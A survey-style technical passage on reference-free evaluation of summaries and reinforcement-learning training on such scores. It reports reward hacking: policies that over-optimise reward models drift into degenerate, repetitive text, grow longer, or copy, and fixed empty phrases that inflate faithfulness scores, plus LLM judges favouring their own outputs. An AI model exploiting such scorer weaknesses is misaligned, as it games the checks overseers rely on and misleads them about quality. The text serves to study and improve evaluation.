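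This score takes little compute, but it depends more on wording than on meaning. A summary that used "fix" instead of "repair" would lose credit. "Unanimously" does not appear in the bridge item, so its weight is zero, and the false summary would score almost the same as the faithful one. Gigant and colleagues acknowledge that a program could score well by stringing together the highest-weighted phrases. They don't consider this a serious problem because other scores would penalise the poor writing, but that is true only if the verifier includes those scores.

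Faithfulness and coverage scores also relate to different expert ratings. When Scialom and colleagues compared QuestEval's precision and recall components with those ratings, precision was more closely related to consistency and recall to relevance. A developer who wants both qualities therefore has to measure both and decide how much weight to give each.

A stated purpose makes coverage easier to judge. If a resident asks when the bridge work starts and what it will cost, the verifier can check for those two facts. The copy contains neither fact, but the faithful and false summaries contain both, so the verifier still needs a separate check for faithfulness.

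## How far reference-free scores of summaries can be trusted

Researchers validate a score for summaries by comparing it with human judgements, either of single summaries or of whole summarisation systems. A score that does well on one comparison can do badly on the other.

### Ranking systems and judging summaries

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, define two ways to compare a reference-free score with human ratings. At the example level, researchers calculate how strongly the score correlates with the human rating across many summaries. At the system level, they take every pair of systems and count how often the score and the human ratings agree on which is better.

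A score can get the averages right while getting single summaries wrong. Suppose two systems each write two summaries of an article:

| | Human rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| System A, first summary | 5 | 3 |
| System A, second summary | 3 | 5 |
| System B, first summary | 3 | 1 |
| System B, second summary | 1 | 3 |

The score averages 4 for system A and 2 for system B, the same as the human ratings. But within each system it ranks the worse summary higher, and its correlation with the ratings across all four summaries is zero.

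Someone choosing between the two systems would never notice this fault. It would be serious in training, though, because GRPO compares summaries of the same source written by the same policy. If system A's two summaries formed a group, the better one would get an advantage of −1 and the worse one +1.

System-level results also tend to improve as researchers add summaries, because errors on single summaries average out. Gigant and colleagues found this with their word-statistics score. A reward depends on one summary, so its errors don't average out in this way. System-level results also vary between datasets. In the same study, a judge based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of relevance on news summaries and 0.63 on summaries of long government reports. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, had correlations of 0.59 on the news summaries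 and 0.92 on the report summaries. The government report dataset has only 12 systems and 18 documents, so its correlations are imprecise.

If a score only accepts or rejects summaries, researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J)/2, where J is the Youden index. A balanced accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than chance, and 75% corresponds to a J of 0.5.

### Scores that follow copied text

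A summary that copies long passages from its source is usually faithful, so a score could agree with human raters just by rewarding copying. Durmus and colleagues tested this on ratings of 16 systems that summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles. They measured copying by density, the average length of the passages a summary copies from its source. Density is a poor test of faithfulness because a false summary can have nearly the same density as a faithful one, as in the bridge item, where the two differ by one word.

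Even so, density correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE, a trained faithfulness checker, and better than FactCC. Both checkers' scores correlated more strongly with density than with the human ratings. DAE had a correlation of 0.76 with density and 0.38 with the ratings, and FactCC had 0.59 and 0.36.

The researchers then looked at how often each measure ranked a pair of systems correctly, first for all the systems and then only for those that were faithful without copying much:

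| Measure | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

In the second group, the first three checkers did worse than chance. To build the last checker, the researchers added a component that tried to predict density from the model's internal representation, and trained the model to make that prediction fail. Without this component, the same model ranked only 27.7% of the pairs in the second group correctly, which suggests that reliance on copying caused much of the failure. However, the last checker's 59.2% is not far above chance, and a subset of 16 systems gives few pairs.

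Durmus and colleagues also examined length and perplexity (how unlikely a text is according to a language model), but only for replies in conversations. On one of three dialogue datasets, the two combined agreed with human raters better than any of the trained scores did. This experiment can't show whether scores for summaries depend on length or perplexity.

The systems and checkers in this study date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful because anyone proposing a new score can easily check whether it beats density or length.

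### One model grading another

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general objection. A summarisation model amounts to a function θ(x, y), which assigns a number to each possible summary y of a source x, and a search for the summary with the highest number. A reference-free score M(x, y) takes the same two texts and also returns a number. Searching for

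argmax_y M(x, y)

therefore turns the score into a summariser. This doesn't work with a reference-based score, which also needs a human summary that the summariser doesn't have.

A developer who wants a high reference-free score can search directly for the summary that maximises it, without building a better model. By definition, no other system can score higher than one that finds this maximum. Deutsch and colleagues argue that other systems will then score well if their outputs resemble those of the score's underlying model. A summary that is better than the one the search finds will lose points for being different, even if a person wrote it.

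They tested this on QuestEval and two scores for translations. For QuestEval, they built each summary by repeatedly adding whichever source sentence raised the score most. On two collections of news summaries, these summaries scored higher on QuestEval than those of any existing system, but on one of the collections they were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with human reference summaries. Nearly all the existing systems also scored higher on QuestEval than the reference summaries.

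The researchers next used their optimised summaries as the references. A question-answering measure of how well a system's summaries matched these references had an average correlation of 0.88 with the system's QuestEval score. In the equivalent translation tests, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.92. Scoring a system without a reference was therefore much like comparing its output with output optimised for that score.

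The translation that a reference-free metric prefers can be badly wrong. One German source sentence describes a man who is not ill but has a terrible hangover. The German word for hangover, "Kater", also means tomcat. Prism-src, which scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, gave the human translation −1.6 and gave a better score, −0.4, to a translation in which the man has "only one powerful cat".

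### What the argument leaves open

The formal part of this argument applies to any function of a source and a summary, including a perfect one. A person who checks a summary against its source also uses only those two texts. If a score were always right, maximising it would produce excellent summaries. Test suites, too, score a program without comparing its text with the reference fix, and optimising for them does harm only where they accept wrong programs. The harm comes from scoring errors among the highest-scoring outputs, and only experiments can show how common those errors are.

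The experiments also have gaps. Deutsch and colleagues did not have people rate the optimised summaries, because a fair comparison would have required rating the other systems' summaries again. They used ROUGE and similar measures instead, which can give a good summary a low score because of its wording. They also assume that the human references are better than the systems' summaries. This is doubtful for news datasets because many of XSum's references contain unsupported material, and the CNN and Daily Mail references used here may also have faults.

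More recent evidence doesn't show a general bias against human text. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries scored higher than models' summaries on four automatic factuality metrics, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. These margins may understate the human advantage. According to the paper, people more often deliberately add outside information to give context, which a check against the source alone penalises.

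A biased score can still rank systems correctly. Ito and colleagues cite a study by Agrawal and others suggesting that a translation model can correctly rank systems that, on average, translate better than it does. Deutsch and colleagues argue that the bias exists even if that study found no harm from it.

Deutsch and colleagues' argument is strongest against using a score to measure progress. Once developers start optimising a score, a higher value may only mean that they have become better at finding outputs it overrates. The argument is weaker against using scores to diagnose how a model behaves, which Deutsch and colleagues themselves recommend. They also accept that judging faithfulness or fluency needs no reference. A drop in a faithfulness score after a change to the model is worth investigating even if nobody trusts the exact value.

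The effect is less clear when the judge is stronger than the policy. Writing more like the judge would improve a weak policy's summaries, so the judge's bias towards its own style could help for a while. The benefit would end once the policy wrote as well as the judge, or sooner if the policy learned to produce summaries that the judge overrates.

### Harmless edits and empty phrases

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) looked for such weaknesses in six scores: QuestEval, SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, the trained evaluator UniEval and a judge based on GPT-4o-mini.

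Researchers trained a small classifier to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six reference-free scores they tested did worse on the hard summaries, which suggests that the scores use similar surface cues. But a mislabelled summary is likely to end up in the hard group, so some of the drop may come from errors in the labels.

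In a second, more direct test, Ramprasad and Wallace took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits, and had GPT-4 rewrite the uncorrected versions without changing their meaning. A good score should rise for the corrections and stay the same for the rewrites. QuestEval scores did not rise meaningfully for the corrections. Four of the other scores rose when the researchers appended a random sentence from the source to the uncorrected summary, often by as much as for a real correction. Only the GPT-4o-mini judge consistently distinguished the corrections from the rewrites. GPT-4 may have introduced some errors into the rewrites, though Ramprasad and Wallace believe this was rare.

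Text with no information about the source can also raise the same four scores. The phrase "the document discusses", submitted as the entire summary, scored over 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Appending a fixed phrase to a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors. In one example, chosen for its large increase, adding the phrase to a claim raised MiniCheck's score from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual cut-off for a supported claim. These increases were often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large and small language models.

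These phrases had little effect on the judge, but it sometimes favored real-world facts over the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it encyclopedia articles altered to contradict well-known facts, each with one summary that matched the altered article and one that was true in the real world. The judge should have scored the first higher, but it scored the second higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. The 3.1% rate is low, but the error is systematic, and it would matter most for sources that contain new or surprising information. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the rate may differ for current judges.

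### Judges that favour their own summaries

LLM judges can also be biased by who wrote a summary. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each choose between a summary it had written and one by another model or a person. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

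All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly against human ones. That isn't a bias if their summaries were better, and the study had no human ratings to check this, so its evidence of bias is indirect. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 agrees, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own with an average probability of 0.3. For each pair of models, the two probabilities added up to more than 1, so on at least some articles the judges disagreed, each favouring its own summary. The same check can't be applied to the comparison with human summaries, because no human judge took part.

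The researchers suspect that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so over 90% of the time, and their preference for their own summaries grew roughly in line with this ability. Swapping the labels that showed who had written each summary reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences on XSum, but had no clear effect on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

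These models are long out of date, so the effect sizes are too. For a current judge, the consequences of the bias depend on how developers use it. If they use the judge to compare models, a preference for its own family directly distorts the ranking. In GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes any bonus that is the same for every sample in a group, so the bias matters only if some of the policy's summaries look more like the judge's own than others do.

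### Finding errors in summaries by newer models

Many older benchmarks contain summaries by models from before ChatGPT, whose errors are easier to find. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains summaries by ten language models from eight families, in which experts marked unsupported passages. It includes mostly summaries on which popular detectors had disagreed, because people learn little from labelling obvious errors. On these, twelve detectors had balanced accuracies of 45% to 58%, so the best had a J of about 0.15. The selection made the test harder, especially for the detectors whose disagreements determined it, so the results don't estimate accuracy on ordinary summaries.

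Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, give a broader picture. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents that a search has found.) They tested detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets. Each figure is a balanced accuracy for whole summaries, and the two OpenAI models used the same prompt:

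| Detector | AggreFact (older models) | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%, which corresponds to a J of 0.55. Changing the wording of the prompt raised o3-mini's score to 68.8% on FaithBench but lowered it to 69.2% on TofuEval.

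Human-annotated examples helped much more. When Tamber and colleagues showed o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article with the experts' annotations, its balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. With these examples, it accepted 74 of the 396 clearly unfaithful summaries and rejected 27 of the 203 faithful ones. A developer could use this method to train on a fixed set of sources, but would first have to pay people to annotate several summaries of each source. Several of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells products in this area and makes one of the detectors tested.

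*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriGray, a benchmark of 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by more recent models, including GPT-5. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful. Averaged over all the models, 9% of sentences followed from the source only with outside knowledge. For example, one source says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus was the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. The claim is true, but a reader can infer it from the source only by knowing that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

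Current detectors had particular difficulty with such sentences and with ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous summary, a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests but not if it is the year of the move, and reading the source more carefully can't settle which one the summary means.

When errors are rare, even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 6% of a model's sentences are unfaithful, and a detector flags 85% of those and 15% of the faithful ones. It flags 5.1% of all sentences correctly and 14.1% wrongly, so only about a quarter of its flags are right. If a verifier had the same error rates, a larger share of its penalties would fall on faithful sentences as the policy improved.

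Errors on single sentences also add up over a summary. In *Averaging Bias*, one person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries in four benchmarks. The labels from Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, differed from the person's on 10.0% to 14.3% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark, and those from Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 28.6%. The summaries averaged about five sentences. If the disagreements were independent, Qwen3-32B's labels would match the person's on every sentence of a five-sentence summary 46% to 59% of the time.

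### When annotators disagree

All these accuracies treat the human labels as correct, but annotators often disagree about faithfulness. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.748 for summaries labelled either consistent or clearly unfaithful, and 0.58 when they included the questionable cases as a separate class. They measured both values after the annotators had discussed their differences, and alpha was sometimes as low as 0 when the annotators worked independently.

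Agreement is lower still on where the errors are. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had two people mark errors in the same texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, their marks overlapped by 0.34 for longer texts and 0.28 for shorter ones, even by the more lenient of two counting methods. On the longer texts, GPT-4o's overlap with one of them was 0.19, and it marked 258 errors to that person's 176. GPT-4o therefore did worse than the second person, but it would have looked much worse with a single annotator, because there would have been no overlap between people to compare its score with.

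The rule for combining labels also matters. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two standard datasets turn three experts' opinions into one label. SummEval counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts give it 5 out of 5, while QAGS-C requires two of the three to approve each sentence. If one expert has a small doubt, the same summary can be inconsistent under the first rule and consistent under the second.

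Atasoy and colleagues compared the labels with the verdicts of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models agreed with 86% to 89% of the labels. On SummEval, where 18.4% of summaries are labelled inconsistent, accepting every summary would match 81.6% of the labels, so accuracy there is a weak measure of how well a model detects inconsistency. Two of the researchers reviewed cases where the label and the two models did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose by 8.5 points.

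This is good evidence that some of the labels are wrong, but not that the models are as accurate as the new figures suggest. The reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding, and no one tested how they would have decided without them. If the reviewers could not agree, a majority vote settled the label, and the two models each had a vote. The review also left out every case in which both models agreed with the original label, so the reviewers could not find mistakes that the label and both models shared.

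Wrong labels limit a judge's measured accuracy. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. A difference of a few points between two judges may then reflect which one better matches the annotators' mistakes. A judge that has learned those mistakes can even score higher than its true accuracy.

It is less clear that relevance has a correct label. Gigant and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people rated summaries without seeing a reference. The raters agreed poorly with each other and tended to favour longer summaries, and their ratings correlated very weakly with ratings made using a reference. A judge that perfectly predicted the ratings made without a reference would therefore do badly at predicting those made with one, and would probably reward length.

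## Training summarisers on reference-free scores

Researchers who train a summariser by reinforcement learning usually start with a model that already writes passable summaries. Many also penalise the summariser for moving away from that model, because no available score measures everything that makes a summary good.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) write the reward for a summary y of a source x as

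R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model does. If training has made a summary ten times as probable, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β = 0.05 the penalty is about 0.12. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy differs from the starting model.

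The penalty makes the policy less likely to settle on a single way of writing. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable, and helps preserve qualities that r doesn't measure. If r measures only faithfulness, for example, little besides the penalty keeps the summaries grammatical.

But the penalty measures distance, not quality. The policy that maximises this objective gives each summary a probability proportional to

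π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In the earlier bridge example, QuestEval could give the false summary a score of 1.0 and the faithful one 0.9. If the starting model writes the faithful summary twice as often as the false one, then with β = 0.05 the difference of 0.1 multiplies the relative probability of the false summary by e², or 7.4, so the trained policy writes it 3.7 times as often as the faithful one. With β = 0.5 the factor is only 1.2 and the faithful summary remains more likely, but a real improvement that raised the score by 0.1 would also have little effect.

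The penalty also can't remove faults that the starting model already has. If that model often invents details, the penalty makes this fault harder to correct through training.

### Rewards from ratings and questions

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each article had four generated summaries and one reference summary, and five crowd workers rated each summary. The paper's conclusion mistakenly describes the data as 2,500 ratings of 500 summaries.

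The reward model takes an article and a summary as input, and was trained to score the better-rated of two summaries higher. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, compared with less than 0.3 for ROUGE. Only 56% of the summaries it identified as good were rated good.

The researchers first used the reward to train a system that picks sentences from the article. Five people rated summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The new system averaged 2.52, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two systems trained on ROUGE. However, the systems also used different learning methods, and the new one received a bonus for choosing any of the article's first three sentences.

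A second experiment is a fairer test because it changed the reward within one existing system, which picks sentences and then rewrites them. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles, and the average rating was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE. The version with the learned reward also limited summaries to 1.2 times the length of the reference summary, so it still needed the reference to set that limit.

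In both systems the policy only chose sentences, which left it few ways to exploit the reward. The policy also couldn't correct mistakes by the model that rewrote them. One article said that the boxer Mayweather had been late and that his opponent Pacquiao promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

In their 2019 study, Scialom and colleagues trained a policy that writes the whole summary. Their reward combined ROUGE-L with two question-answering scores that need no reference. Instead of a KL penalty, they mixed reinforcement learning with ordinary training on reference summaries. Three people then rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10:

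| Reward | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| All three scores, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| All three scores, weights learned from ratings | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Learned weights, plus articles without references | 6.40 | 6.75 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised the ROUGE-L score from 37.4 to 41.6 but made the summaries almost unreadable. They often began sensibly and then turned into meaningless text. Training on the question-answering scores avoided most of this damage and improved relevance.

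For the last row, half of the training articles had no reference summaries, so only the question-answering scores could reward the policy on those articles. Relevance rose further but readability fell, and no one rated faithfulness. The experiment therefore supports using these scores as part of a reward, but it doesn't show how they would work without any reference summaries in training.

### When further optimisation made summaries worse

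Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on these comparisons to score the preferred summary higher. If two summaries' scores differ by 1, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this reward wrote summaries that people preferred to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on references. When people rated separate qualities, coverage improved most. The researchers had trained the raters closely and chose the same summary as them 77% of the time, so there is good reason to think these preferences reflected the intended standard.

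They next trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with different penalties, and had people compare their summaries with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as the reward rose.

The KL divergence at which this happens depends on how the developer optimises the score. Choosing the best of 512 samples gives a divergence of 5.2, while the final trained policies reached 14 and 18. Yet people judged sampled summaries and those from trained policies to be about equally good when their average reward was the same. A divergence limit that is safe for one method therefore may not suit the other. The score matters too, since summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked in quality sooner than those chosen by the reward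 models, and at a much lower level.

A policy with a divergence of about 250, for example, began its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of unrelated posts had the same misspellings and accusations of stubbornness, and ended with a plea for help. They still conveyed the rough gist, so a score for coverage alone might not have caught the problem.

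Tests of the finished reward models suggest how some of these habits could earn reward. The researchers appended "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for a larger one.

The larger reward model agreed with human raters on 71% of comparisons between summaries from a small starting model, but on only 62% of those between summaries produced after reinforcement learning. The drop may mostly reflect the later summaries being closer in quality, rather than the policy exploiting the reward model, since two people agreed on only about 60% of the later comparisons.

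### Training on entailment

A reward can also measure a single quality. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used as the reward an entailment model's estimate of the log-probability that a source implies its summary. They trained on XSum, whose one-sentence reference summaries often contain unsupported details, and compared a weak penalty (equivalent to β of about 0.11) with a stronger one (about 0.25).

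Three people answered yes-or-no questions about each summary of 100 articles. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers:

| Summaries | Supported by the article | Includes what matters | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |
| Starting model | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Trained, stronger penalty | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Trained, weak penalty | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

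The version trained with the weak penalty did better on all three questions. One likely reason is that the starting model had learned from the references, so staying close to it meant continuing to add unsupported details. The two versions also used different sampling settings during training, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

The researchers also used the entailment model to remove unsupported references before ordinary training. This raised the share of supported summaries to only 31.3%, so using the same model as a reward was much more effective.

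The entailment model scored the summaries more favourably than the human raters did. By its verdicts, the share of supported summaries rose from 64% to 95% with the weak penalty. Raters were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation, which explains part of the gap, but the entailment model also missed real errors. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 added a small detail, such as a name, a number or a job title. The entailment model had accepted most of those 28, and training on its verdicts can't teach a policy to avoid errors it doesn't detect.

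### Copying and leaving things out

A faithfulness reward gives no credit for condensing or rewording, so a policy can earn it by copying. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, density (the measure of copying used earlier) rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words with the weak penalty. The share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but it would rise somewhat even without more copying if the policy stopped inventing names.

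Human feedback can reward copying too. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which raters preferred copied text and the model learned to copy heavily. The researchers on that project often disagreed with the raters. When Stiennon and colleagues trained their own models on human preferences, the share of copied word pairs rose from 49% to 53% in the smaller model and fell from 49% to 46% in the larger one.

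A summariser can also stay faithful by saying less, because it then makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Faithfulness scores don't measure coverage, and a fall in length is the first sign that coverage is suffering. Roit and colleagues' summaries shrank from an average of 21.7 tokens to 17.7. The researchers examined 60 cases in which a change during training had reversed the entailment model's label, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail, such as why the police had arrested two people. In 13 it had used a vaguer description, for example replacing "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth".

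Raters also found the shorter summaries better at including what matters, so the shortening did not make them worse here. Many of the lost details may have been unsupported or unimportant. But a reader who needs to know where the astronauts landed would consider that detail important, and checking summaries against a list of key facts would detect its loss more reliably than asking raters a general question about importance.

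The problem was much worse in a small model. With the same settings, a 220-million-parameter policy learned to write summaries about half as long as the references, while the summaries from an 11-billion-parameter policy changed only slightly in length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model is a better anchor because it assigns lower probabilities to uninformative summaries.

### Growing longer and writing for the judge

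A reward for general quality can instead make summaries longer. People comparing two short summaries tend to choose the more informative one, and Stiennon and colleagues' policies learned to write longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's advantage over a model trained only on references.

The reward model favoured longer summaries more strongly than people did. When an editor improved a summary by lengthening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 89% of the time, and people preferred it equally often. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the new version higher 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

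The effect is clear in a comparison with a policy trained on a faithfulness reward. Roit and colleagues found that summaries of the Reddit posts averaged 37 tokens from Stiennon's larger policy and 27 from their own entailment-trained policy, about the same as from its starting model. Their policy also scored higher on faithfulness, but that comparison involved no human judges, and one of the two faithfulness scores came from the model that had supplied the reward.

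In such cases, a quality score doesn't measure the value of brevity. Comparing summaries of similar length can separate the effect of length from quality. Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length statistically, which lowered their policies' preference rates by about five points. People still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, so most of its lead remained.

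Changes in style are harder to measure. A policy can adopt whatever phrasing a judge scores highly, whether or not it helps readers, and the change looks like progress if the same judge evaluates the result. Counting phrases that recur in summaries of unrelated sources can expose the most obvious cases, such as the repeated pleas for help, but detecting the others requires human evaluators or a judge with different preferences.

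### Gains confirmed only by another judge

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, Qwen3-8B, as both the policy and the judge. The model writes four summaries of a news article and compares every pair several times, in both orders. Each summary's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If the comparisons give a clear ranking, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The best of four unfaithful summaries would therefore still get a large positive advantage.

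The model also earns a reward as a judge when its verdict agrees with the overall ranking. This encourages consistency, but a judge can be consistent by always preferring the same empty phrase. The method has no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective directly keeps the policy near its starting point.

GPT-4o gave the trained model's summaries a win rate of 62.8% against the original model's, and GPT-4 Turbo gave similar verdicts. The two judges come from the same company, so their agreement is weak evidence that human readers would notice an improvement. The trained model's summaries were also 12% longer. Its win rate against a policy trained on ROUGE-L was 99.2%, but its summaries were nearly five times as long as that policy's, which makes the result hard to interpret.

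*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) likewise used GPT-4.1 as its evaluator, because people take a long time to read several source documents for every summary. On a set of news stories, GPT-4.1 preferred summaries from the policy trained on a topic-based reward to those from an ordinarily trained one 64% of the time when they were presented in one order and 57% in the other. Reversing the order therefore changed the result by seven points, as much as the topic-trained policy's lead over 50% in the less favourable order.

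*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write short profiles of users from several sources. One version was trained on a reward based on log-probabilities and learned to exploit it. A separate judge, an OpenAI o1 model, gave that version lower scores for accuracy and conciseness. Human annotators verified the judge's scores and reasons, but they saw these first, which made them more likely to agree with the judge than if they had rated the profiles independently.

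### What the remedies achieved

Combining several scores helps only if their weights suit the task. In Scialom and colleagues' experiment, replacing equal weights with weights learned from human ratings raised readability from 5.94 to 6.96 and barely changed relevance. The topic-based reward also worked better when combined with ROUGE. GPT-4.1 then chose the policy's summaries over those of the ordinarily trained policy 71% to 78% of the time, up from 57% to 64%.

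*SAW* (2026) changes the weights of different objectives during training. It scores summaries of Reddit posts by giving a Gemini model both the post and a human-written summary. Including the human-written summary should make the scores steadier, but it means the scoring is no longer reference-free.

Developers can also build a cost for length into the reward. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarise an AI agent's history so that another model can reconstruct hidden parts of it. A judge scores the precision and recall of each reconstruction, and the reward subtracts

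λ · |S| / L_max

where |S| is the summary's length, L_max is the maximum length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.5 and the maximum is 1,000 tokens, another 100 tokens cost 0.05, so they are worth adding only if they raise precision and recall by more than that in total.

Ou and colleagues control length within each comparison. A win counts only if the two summaries differ in length by less than about 20%, and it counts for more if the winner is shorter. A 90-token summary that beats a 100-token one scores 1.11, while a 110-token summary that beats it scores 0.91. Average output passed 1,000 tokens within a few training steps without this rule, but stayed around 600 with it. The rule clearly stopped the growth, but this result doesn't show that 600 tokens is a good length for a news summary.

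A separate evaluator is useful because it can catch errors that the reward misses. The human raters found many such errors in the entailment-trained summaries, and also confirmed that the summaries had really improved. A second automatic score costs less than human rating, but it helps only where its errors differ from those of the reward.

Stopping early also depends on such an evaluator. The reward was still rising while Stiennon and colleagues' summaries were getting worse, so they could see the decline only because people compared policies at different stages of optimisation.

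## Rubrics, judges, evaluating agents and user feedback

A rubric lists the criteria on which a judge scores an output. It can cover qualities that neither a test suite nor a faithfulness checker measures, such as whether a patch changes more code than necessary or whether a summary answers the reader's question. The judge is usually a language model, so its verdict on any criterion can be wrong.

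### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions in four steps:

1. A language model reads a reference answer to each question and writes 7 to 20 criteria for a good answer.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
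3. During training, a judge decides for each criterion whether the policy's answer meets it.
4. A script adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight.

GRPO then uses the result like any other reward.

Suppose an issue reports that the faulty median function from earlier gives wrong results for even-length lists. The table shows how two patches score on a short rubric. One patch fixes the function but also edits an unrelated function, and the other only adds a comment.

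| Criterion | Weight | Fix plus unrelated edit | Comment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the two middle elements of an even-length list | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Still returns the middle element of an odd-length list | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the existing tests as strict as before | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes only the median function | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.89** | **0.67** |

The comment fixes nothing, yet it earns two-thirds of the marks by doing no damage.

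The next rubric scores the three bridge summaries for the resident who wants to know when work starts and what it will cost. (The false summary claims that the vote was unanimous, and the copy repeats only the sentence about the vote.)

| Criterion | Weight | Faithful | False | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the starting date | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the cost | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes no claim that the source doesn't support | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
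| Says that the council approved the repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.7** | **0.4** |

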